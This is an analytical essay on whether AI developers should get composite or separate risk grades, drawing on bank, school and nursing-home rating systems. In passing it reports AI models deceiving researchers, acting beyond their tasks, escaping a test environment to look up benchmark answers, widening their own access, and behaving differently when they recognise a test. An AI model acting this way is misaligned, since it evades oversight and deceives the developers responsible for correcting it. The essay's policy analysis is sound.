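An AI developer's risks do not share a common outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a harm that people cause intentionally and directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably, and studies cases that no human intends. Filters that keep a model from explaining how to grow a virus do little to prevent it from deceiving its developers.

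Theft fits the premise less well. A stolen model would hurt people mainly through what the thief did with it, so theft is another route to misuse.

A supporter of composites could reply that all these risks can be measured on one scale, expected severe harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate it. They divide a danger into scenarios and estimate, for each one, how many attackers would try, how often, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Experts then judge how a model's test scores should change those estimates. The method is meant to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and to support decisions about releasing models.

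Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to apply this approach to several risks. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected annual harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. This figure is very rough. It is based on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the low end would reduce the result to about $14 billion. They also chose many of the other inputs themselves, and the figure leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders.

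The study compares its estimate with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident and the estimate is an annual total. Even the model's low estimate for public access is above $1 billion, but the model can't reliably show how far above. The other two risks in the study were harder to measure.

| Risk | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Dollars of added harm a year | A rough estimate, well above $1 billion for public access |
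| Biological weapons | Casualties | No estimate, because there is too little evidence |
| AI that automates AI research | Speed of AI progress | A proposed threshold of five times the usual speed for at least three months, with no estimate of harm |

The search for a common measure therefore ended with three units. Governments convert deaths into dollars for other purposes, but here there is no estimate of deaths to convert. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet, even for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts largely expected the field to need several models rather than one.

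A supervisor can avoid deciding how many dollars a death is worth by setting separate limits for casualties and damage. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Separate limits are enough for a composite that records whether any risk is over its limit, but a composite that adds the risks together still requires converting casualties and damage into a common unit.

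Even if the risks could be converted perfectly into one unit, the total would not show who gets hurt. Suppose a developer cuts the expected harm from cyberattacks by $5 billion and lets the expected harm from weapons rise by $4 billion. Total expected harm falls by $1 billion, but the people now more likely to die have no reason to accept the trade. This problem hardly arises for the deposit insurance fund, because it bears the loss whatever made the bank fail.

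### When strength in one area can offset weakness in another

In these risk models, one protection can make up for another when an attacker has to get past both. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's refusals, avoid the developer's monitoring and then break into a company's network, with a 50% chance of success at each step. The chance of succeeding at all three is 12.5%. If better monitoring cuts the chance at that step to 10%, the total falls to 2.5%, even though the refusals are as weak as before.

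Offsetting works much less well when the attacker has a choice of routes. With a 50% chance of getting a dangerous model by evading the safeguards on the public version, and a separate 50% chance of stealing it, the attacker's total chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 75%

Perfect security against theft would still leave a 50% chance. The premise therefore holds for alternative routes and separate harms, but not for protections that an attacker must defeat one after another. A grade for misuse safeguards can reasonably let one layer compensate for another, but a composite grade should not let good security compensate for bad safeguards.

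The areas may also share a cause, such as poor governance, though the premise seems to imply that they are unrelated. A company's testing, security and incident reports may all suffer if its directors ignore its safety staff. Rossi made a similar case for treating bank management as an early warning. A model's abilities also tend to improve together. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A composite loses less information when the grades move together more closely.

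Shared causes suggest that one grade could be informative, but they also make offsetting more dangerous. The 12.5% in the three-step example depends on each protection working or failing independently. If the same careless management decides whether all three work, the attacker's chance could be as high as 50%. An average would not reflect this, because each protection would look no worse than before. A supervisor could capture the shared cause by grading governance separately, and directors would also see what to fix.

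### Weights without a failure record

Researchers could compare CAMELS ratings with about 550 bank failures. The catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, but the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI was involved.

Experts could set the weights instead. For one of the cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues asked nine specialists for estimates, let them discuss their differences, and asked again. The estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. They also varied more when the specialists had to imagine AI that could do harder tasks, so expert weights would be least reliable for the most capable AI.

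Experts on loss of control disagree too. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), eight of them ranked five scenarios by risk. Nearly every scenario received each of the five ranks at least once. One or two unusual answers can produce that pattern in such a small group, so the experts may have agreed more than it suggests. But a supervisor who averaged their rankings would get precise weights that perhaps few of them would accept.

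Simulated failures are another substitute for real ones. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares a single loss-of-control score with how often 13 models failed in contained scenarios. Each area of risk has five scenarios with 20 versions each, so the 13 models give 65 pairs of scores and failure rates per area. Unlike a survey of opinions, tests like this can show that a score is wrong. But a model may behave differently in a simulation, especially if it recognizes the test. The study also covers only loss of control, so it can't show how much weight that risk should have relative to biological weapons.

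Graders can reach an overall verdict without weighting the components, as Uuk and colleagues did for loss of control. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as deception and self-preservation, and graded the evidence for each property separately. They did not model how the properties combine, but they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it is limited, not that it is unlikely. The evidence covered models only up to mid-2025.

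Some of these grades depended heavily on how strict the graders were. The evidence on whether models understand their own situation was graded "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". No study received a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real use.

The lack of a failure record also weakens separate grades. Nobody has shown that a developer with a B for its safety framework goes on to cause less harm than one with a D. That gap is a reason to doubt any precise grade for an AI developer, but a composite adds more untested judgments about how much each area matters.

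### How quickly a grade goes out of date

An AI developer's risks can change a great deal in the 12 to 18 months that many banks go between examinations. Anterola and colleagues compare results from a test in which models try to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not finish in any of ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 finished in two out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, but no earlier model had finished at all.

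More frequent grading would help. A supervisor of AI developers could regrade dangerous abilities before each major release and review governance once a year, but frequent releases would make this a lot of work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, released two more GPT-6 models that month and planned another for October. Some experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that evaluators and risk modelers had the resources to keep up.

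Separate grades go out of date as quickly as the composite that combines them, but each can carry its own date. If the composite uses fixed weights, those go out of date too. A weight for cyberattacks that seemed reasonable in February 2026 might have been too low by April.

### A release still needs a yes or no

Even if all four premises were true, an official would still have to combine the risks to decide whether a developer may release a model, just as an official combines a holding company's grades to decide whether it has well-managed status. Refusing to combine the risks openly would only leave the official's reasons unstated.

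This objection is correct, but it supports a narrower kind of composite than a grade for the whole company, because a release decision concerns one model and one way of making it available. A grade of C for the company would not settle who should have access to a given model. Under the central estimates of Anterola and colleagues, the most capable models exceed the acceptable level of cyber risk if the public can use them, but not if only the developer's own staff can. If access is limited to vetted customers, whether the models exceed that level depends on how well the vetting and monitoring work.

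One possible rule is that an official approves a release only if every risk is below its own limit. This is a worst-component rule, and its pass-or-fail result is a composite with two possible grades. Someone who accepts the rule can't consistently object to all composites, but can still object to a single grade for the whole company.

The rule works only for risks that somebody has assessed against a limit. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it required no such step for Mythos Preview, even though that model did better on the network test. Anthropic could take precautions anyway, but a rule based on each company's own thresholds would have treated the more capable model more leniently.

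### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar adds that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

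The decision fits the premise about offsetting, because a failure in one area was enough to stop the release. The model had only narrowly missed the standard and was expected to be more useful, so it might well have passed on an average score. But the reports don't give its results for weapons or cyberattacks, so it may have had other weaknesses.

OpenAI also reached a yes-or-no decision without a record of catastrophes and without having to compare deception with biological weapons. It needed only a standard for alignment and the willingness to apply it. This supports the general objection that decisions are possible even though the risks differ, but it does not support averaging the risks.

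The case is harder to turn into a grade for the company. OpenAI had trained a model that deceived its researchers, but its tests had caught the problem and its managers had acted on the results. In a composite, the good oversight might cancel out the deception and leave OpenAI's grade unchanged. With separate grades, the model could fail on alignment while the company got credit for governance.

An annual grade for OpenAI would also have been of little use here, because the problem was in a model due out within weeks and only an assessment before release could have caught it.

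### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot's own test measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

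| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

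Removing this material would do little about other dangers. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, a problem closer to loss of control. An average that rewarded Moonshot for reducing cyber risk could hide a weakness of that kind, because a better score on one risk can offset a worse score on another.

The premise about different harms is weaker here, because publishing a model's weights raises the risk of several kinds of misuse at once, much as poor governance could. Users can then remove the model's safeguards and run it without monitoring, whether they want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

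Publishing a model also makes it hard to compare companies on security against theft, since nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download. A supervisor could leave this component out of Moonshot's average, but the company would then avoid a component that its competitors may do badly on. Failing Moonshot on it would penalize the company for choosing to publish, which has little to do with how well it guards its computers.

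Moonshot judged its model partly by what was already available. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports the company's stated aim of not publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, but the version without the cuts would have scored above it. Under this standard, a company's grade can improve because a competitor has released something more dangerous, even though the total risk has risen.

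Timing matters more in this case than in OpenAI's. In July, UK and US government testers found K3 "significantly below" the most recent frontier models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Three months later, K3's successor solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test. A supervisor could have regraded the company in November, but by then people could download the weights, and Moonshot could not recall them. Frequent regrading is therefore adequate only when a developer can still withdraw the model.

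### Which composites the argument rules out

The table shows how far each premise, as qualified by its objections, counts against three kinds of composite and against using separate grades alone.

| Premise | Average | Composite set by judgment | Worst-component composite | Separate grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harms | Strongly | Strongly, if it is meant to measure total risk | Only if the limits are not comparable | No |
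| No offsetting between areas | Strongly | Only if the examiner allows offsetting | No | No |
| No failure record | Strongly | Strongly | Partly, because the limits are untested | Partly, for the same reason |
| Fast change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The premise about offsetting is an objection only to averaging and to judgments that work like averaging. The speed of change is a problem for any grade that stays in force too long, so it gives little reason to prefer separate grades to a composite.

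The harms differ from one another, and there is no record of past failures. These problems are more serious when examiners set the composite by judgment, especially in combination. A bank examiner who weighs poor liquidity against good earnings is estimating the chance that the bank will fail, and later failures can show whether such estimates tend to be right. An examiner who weighs cyberattacks against loss of control must also decide how much each harm matters, and later disasters could not show that this decision was correct. The disagreements among experts suggest that two examiners with the same evidence could give a developer quite different composites.

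The easiest composite grade to defend is one equal to the worst component grade. It requires no weights, and a good grade in one area cannot offset a bad one in another, but a given grade has to be about equally serious in every area. Such a composite is easier to justify for a model than for a company, because the question for a model is whether it may be released in a particular way, while a company can have one model that fails, another that passes and managers who handled both well.

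## Different rating structures applied to the same AI developers

A composite equal to the worst component grade may be the easiest kind to defend, but a supervisor who applied it to whole companies could fail most of them. An invented example makes it possible to compare this rule with others. A supervisor grades four developers on four components:

- misuse safeguards, which keep customers from using models for cyberattacks or weapons
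- control of the AI agents that the developer runs in its own work
- model security, which protects model weights from theft
- governance by directors and managers

Grades of 1 and 2 are satisfactory, while 3 and 4 stand for Deficient-1 and Deficient-2 in the LFI system.

| Developer | Misuse safeguards | Agent control | Model security | Governance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Hundreds of contractors could copy its model weights |
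| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Small faults everywhere |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Agents can widen their own access unnoticed, and managers ignored warnings about it |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Agents can do the same, but managers found the gap and are closing it |

### How four rules treat them

The first three rules are formulas. The fourth follows CAMELS, in which an examiner chooses a composite that is generally no more than one grade better than the worst component.

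| To pass, a developer needs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average of 2 or better | Pass (1.75) | Pass (2.00) | Pass (2.00) | Pass (1.75) |
| No grade worse than 2 (worst-component rule) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| At most one 3 and no 4 (counting rule) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A judged composite of 2 or better | Fail | Pass | Examiner decides | Examiner decides |

Developer A ties for first on the average, although its security problem is the most serious fault in the group. Developer B, the only one without a deficient grade, ties for last. Changing the spacing between grades could correct this ranking, but A would still pass unless a 4 counted as more than 5.

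An average can also be stricter than the counting rule. A developer with grades of 2, 2, 2 and 3 passes the counting rule but fails on its average of 2.25. Of the 256 possible profiles, 66 pass on the average, 48 under the counting rule and 16 under the worst-component rule. Of the 66 that pass on the average, 16 include a 4.

Under the judged composite, A can get no better than a 3. The limit allows a 2 for both C and D, so the examiner has to look at the reasons for their grades. A 2 would suit D, whose managers are closing the gap, and a 3 would suit C. A formula based on the grades alone can't reflect whether managers are fixing a fault. But C and D can't know their results in advance, and another examiner might decide differently.

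### Splitting and merging components

Suppose the supervisor splits agent control into two components, one for limits on what agents can do and one for monitoring them. D's fault affects both, so D gets two 3s and now fails the counting rule, although the company has not changed.

If the supervisor instead merges agent control with governance, C's two 3s become one and C passes. D's merged grade is harder to set because examiners must combine a 3 with a 1. If they choose a 2, D passes even the worst-component rule, although its agents can still widen their own access.

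| Developer | Counting rule: original | Split | Merged | Average: original | Split | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.75 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.67 |
| D | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.67 or 2.00 |

After the split, C also fails the average, and A's average improves because its 4 is now one of five grades. The merger moves C from joint last to first, or to joint first if D's merged grade is a 2.

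Splitting a grade can also change results under the worst-component rule if the grade combined a weak area with a stronger one. B's 2 for agent control might become a 1 for limits and a 3 for monitoring, and then no developer would pass.

The number of deficient grades a counting rule allows has to suit the number of components. If each component has an independent 10% chance of a 3 and no chance of a 4, a rule that allows at most one 3 passes 97% of developers when there are three components, 89% when there are six and 74% when there are ten. Applying the Federal Reserve's rule for three components to a longer list would make it much stricter.

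A supervisor could try to prevent this by letting each fault lower only one grade. In May 2026 the FFIEC asked whether its proposed changes to the management rating would effectively limit the use of a single finding in several ratings. Such a limit would protect D after the split, but C could argue that its two 3s also come from one fault. Examiners would then have to decide whether ignoring a warning is a separate failure from the gap.

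Public rating systems change their components too. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, proposed new report cards in 2025 and then reduced the number of areas to grade. According to Schools Week's *Ofsted report cards*, Ofsted merged attendance with behaviour, and the development of teaching with the curriculum. A school with poor attendance and good behaviour now gets one grade for both.

*Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* tests a change of this kind in the US, where Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. It adds a measure of staffing instability to the staffing rating. Among government-owned homes, 13% would lose a star and 6% would gain one, compared with 9% and 12% of for-profit homes. The change may make the rating more accurate, but it would move homes up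 or down without any change in how they are run.

Splitting a component in two may also affect examiners who combine grades by judgment. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* is based on the conjecture that people start by giving every item on a list equal weight and then adjust too little. If so, agent control would count for more once it appears as two items, and D would be more likely to get a 3 overall. But Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages across large groups do not describe how individuals behave. A particular examiner might give the two items the same total weight as the original one. A supervisor could test for the effect by giving examiners the same file with different lists of components.

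### Letting governance cap the result

If a developer's overall result could be no better than its governance grade, only C would be affected, because the other three have satisfactory governance. C would fail under the average, and the examiner could no longer give it a composite of 2. It already fails under the other two rules.

The cap would affect more developers if the components were merged. Developer C would lose the pass it gained from the merger, and Developer D would also fail if its merged grade were a 3, even though its governance alone deserves a 1. A supervisor who wants a cap should therefore define the component that triggers the cap narrowly.

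The management rating similarly acts as a cap in US banking law, but the cap does not apply to large holding companies because no component of their LFI rating is called "management". A supervisor of AI developers would therefore need to name the capping component in the rule. Otherwise, renaming a component later could remove the cap.

A cap on security instead of governance would stop A from passing on its average and would not affect C. Ofsted treats safeguarding, the protection of children from harm, similarly, marking it only as "met" or "not met", separately from the graded areas. This prevents high grades for teaching from masking a danger to pupils, but it doesn't show how serious a concern is.

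### Deciding a release

Suppose each developer wants to offer a new model to customers through its own servers. An official needs a recent yes-or-no answer for each risk the release would increase. Company grades can help, but they don't replace tests of the model.

A's 4 for security is serious, but refusing the release would not remove the danger, because contractors can already copy the weights. A more relevant decision is whether A may keep or train such a model at all before it fixes its security. D's agents may be unsafe for D's own research even if customers can safely use the same model as a chatbot. The counting rule would let D use the agents in its research and release the chatbot, while the worst-component rule would allow neither.

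The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based release and security decisions on different risk levels. Release depended on a model's risk level after safeguards, but the need for stronger security depended on its risk level before them, which makes sense if someone who steals the model can remove the safeguards.

Later documents leave more to judgment and cover internal use as well as public releases. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI also applies its governance framework to some models it uses only internally, because they might circumvent oversight. For D, the decision to use a model internally matters more than the decision to release it.

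Release decisions therefore need component grades and a separate rule for each kind of decision. If A's only rating were an overall 3, the official would still have to find out whether the reason for it was relevant to the release.

### Allocating examiners

A supervisor with limited staff needs to know which developers to visit first and which specialists to send. Ranking developers by their average would work badly because it would put A and D at the bottom of the list. Prioritizing developers that fail the counting rule would put A and C at the top, but it would not show that A is more urgent, and it would leave D off the list even though D's agents have the same fault as C's.

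With component grades, the supervisor can send security specialists to A at once and one team of agent specialists to both C and D. That team could then check whether D's repair would work at C. The FFIEC's May 2026 text similarly describes CAMELS as useful for "categorizing institutions with deficiencies in particular component areas".

A composite is more useful when there are thousands of firms, as with community banks, because nobody can compare all their profiles. With about a dozen AI developers and four components, a supervisor would have only about 50 grades to read. It would still help if an examiner noted which faults were connected, as they were at C.

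A supervisor does not need an exact threshold to allocate examiners. If it sends a team to a sound developer by mistake, it loses some weeks of work and can send the team elsewhere next time.

### Informing the public

The best evidence for a public composite comes from nursing homes. Medicare had published separate quality measures since 2002, but Penn LDI, a health economics institute, reports that these initially had little effect on people's choices. In December 2008 Medicare added an overall star rating. *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (Werner, Konetzka and Polsky, 2016) found that one-star homes then lost about 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained about 6%. The market share of homes with two, three or four stars changed little.

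These results show that people responded to the composite, but not whether they chose better homes. A bad composite does more harm when people respond to it strongly. If the supervisor published averages, for example, customers might move to A because it tied for the highest score.

The comparison with AI is also limited because a family that picks a bad nursing home sees the consequences itself. If someone steals A's model and uses it for an attack, the victims may never have been A's customers. Customers therefore have less reason to act on a poor security grade, and publishing the grade would have to influence A more through voters, journalists and A's own staff.

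England has moved in the opposite direction. When Ofsted consulted on its inspections, parents and professionals wanted it to drop the single overall grade for each school. Parents preferred clear assessments in more categories, while professionals leaned towards written descriptions. According to Ofsted's announcement, the new report cards have both, with five grades from "Urgent improvement" to "Exceptional".

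The two cases are compatible. The nursing home report card condensed 12 measures, and *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* points out that such measures are often uncorrelated and give consumers mixed messages. Four component grades with plain names are much easier to read, so the public could probably use them for each AI developer, especially with a sentence explaining every 3 and 4. But the English consultation shows only what people asked for, and a study like the one on nursing homes would be needed to learn whether they act on component grades.

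### A composite alone

The strongest case for publishing or using only a composite depends on the examiner's judgment. With it, an examiner can allow for connected faults and unforeseen dangers. It also keeps a developer from working out the easiest way to pass, so the developer must address whatever the examiner is likely to find most worrying, which may be the real problem.

The developer can still try to influence the examiner. If the composite depends on managers' willingness to fix faults, as it does under the 1996 CAMELS text, C has a reason to produce an impressive plan just before the examination. C could hire a head of agent safety and promise new controls within a year. The examiner might then give C a composite of 2, and outsiders would not see a separate grade showing agent control still at 3. Checking whether C kept its earlier promises would make this harder.

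If the composite is an average, A doesn't need to persuade anyone, because it can leave its security as it is and keep its other grades high. When one component is much cheaper to improve than the others, an average encourages a developer to spend its money on that component.

Developers can also prepare for an examination under any rating structure. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* reports criticism that nursing homes can predict their regular inspections, which come every 9 to 15 months, and fix problems before inspectors arrive. A developer could similarly restrict its agents for a month before an examination. Unannounced checks and logs from the rest of the year would help examiners detect this.

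### Components alone

With separate grades, nobody has to decide how much theft matters compared with misuse. Readers can use the grades that bear on their own decisions, and A's directors can see immediately that security is the problem. Separate grades may be the most honest option while nobody has the evidence to set weights, because they require raters to make the fewest claims.

Separate grades are weaker when somebody has to act on them. Under an earlier policy, the English government might change a school's management after two "requires improvement" judgements. When the government dropped the single overall grade, the Department for Education (2024) said it would instead offer such schools support from a high-performing school. That may be a better response, but the change shows that removing a composite can also mean replacing the decisions based on it.

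Without a rule, a developer can argue about each decision separately. D could say that its agent control grade is irrelevant to a release, then argue a month later, when it wants to expand its use of agents, that its excellent governance makes up for that grade. Officials might accept an argument from D and reject the same argument from C without having to explain the difference.

A developer can also choose which grades to advertise. Developer A could truthfully tell customers that it had received the top grade in three of four areas. Requiring developers to show all four grades together would limit this, though journalists might then average them, recreating the composite score that the supervisor had avoided.

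### Components with a published decision rule

A published rule keeps the detail of the component grades and makes the result predictable. Developer A can see why it failed, and an outsider who has the grades can check whether the supervisor treated developers C and D consistently. The supervisor can also write different rules for releases and for internal use of agents.

A published rule makes it easier to notice when the standard changes. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Michael Barr wrote that the new counting rule "effectively redefines the term 'well managed'". He could identify exactly what had changed and vote against it. If examiners had instead gradually become more generous with a composite score based on judgment, there might have been no vote.

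But a developer can read the rule as easily as an outsider can. B passes under every rule, and the table gives the smallest improvement that would let each of the other developers pass.

| Developer | Average | Worst-component rule | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Already passes | Security from 4 to 2 | Security from 4 to 3 |
| C | Already passes | Agent control and governance, both from 3 to 2 | Either of them from 3 to 2 |
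| D | Already passes | Agent control from 3 to 2 | Already passes |

Under the counting rule, A can stop improving its security while that security is still deficient. C can fix only the cheaper of its two problems, perhaps by appointing new directors and leaving the agents as they are. D can keep its one 3 and let every other grade slip to 2. The worst-component rule allows less of this, but a developer with several deficient grades gains nothing until it has fixed them all, so it may give up on passing and fix none.

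People can game grades they take seriously. For *INS, OUTS, AND UNINTENDED CONSEQUENCES OF THE CMS NURSING HOME QUALITY MEASURES*, Davila, Shippee and colleagues (2019) interviewed 110 nursing home staff, partly about how homes try to raise their star ratings. The staff regarded the measures as important indicators of quality. C's managers might likewise believe that agent control matters and still start with the repair that gets them a pass soonest.

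The developers would also lobby over the list of components. C would want agent control merged with governance, and D would oppose splitting it. Each could make a credible technical case without mentioning its own grades. If the supervisor fixes the list and the rule before grading anyone, the developers will at least have to guess which version would help them.

A developer may also bet that the supervisor will never impose the penalty. One commenter on the LFI changes said the Federal Reserve had never revoked a company's status as a financial holding company. The Federal Reserve replied that losing well-managed status can matter in other ways. An AI supervisor's willingness to impose the penalty would be tested when a commercially important model failed the rule. If the supervisor made an exception, other developers would learn that they could ask for one too.
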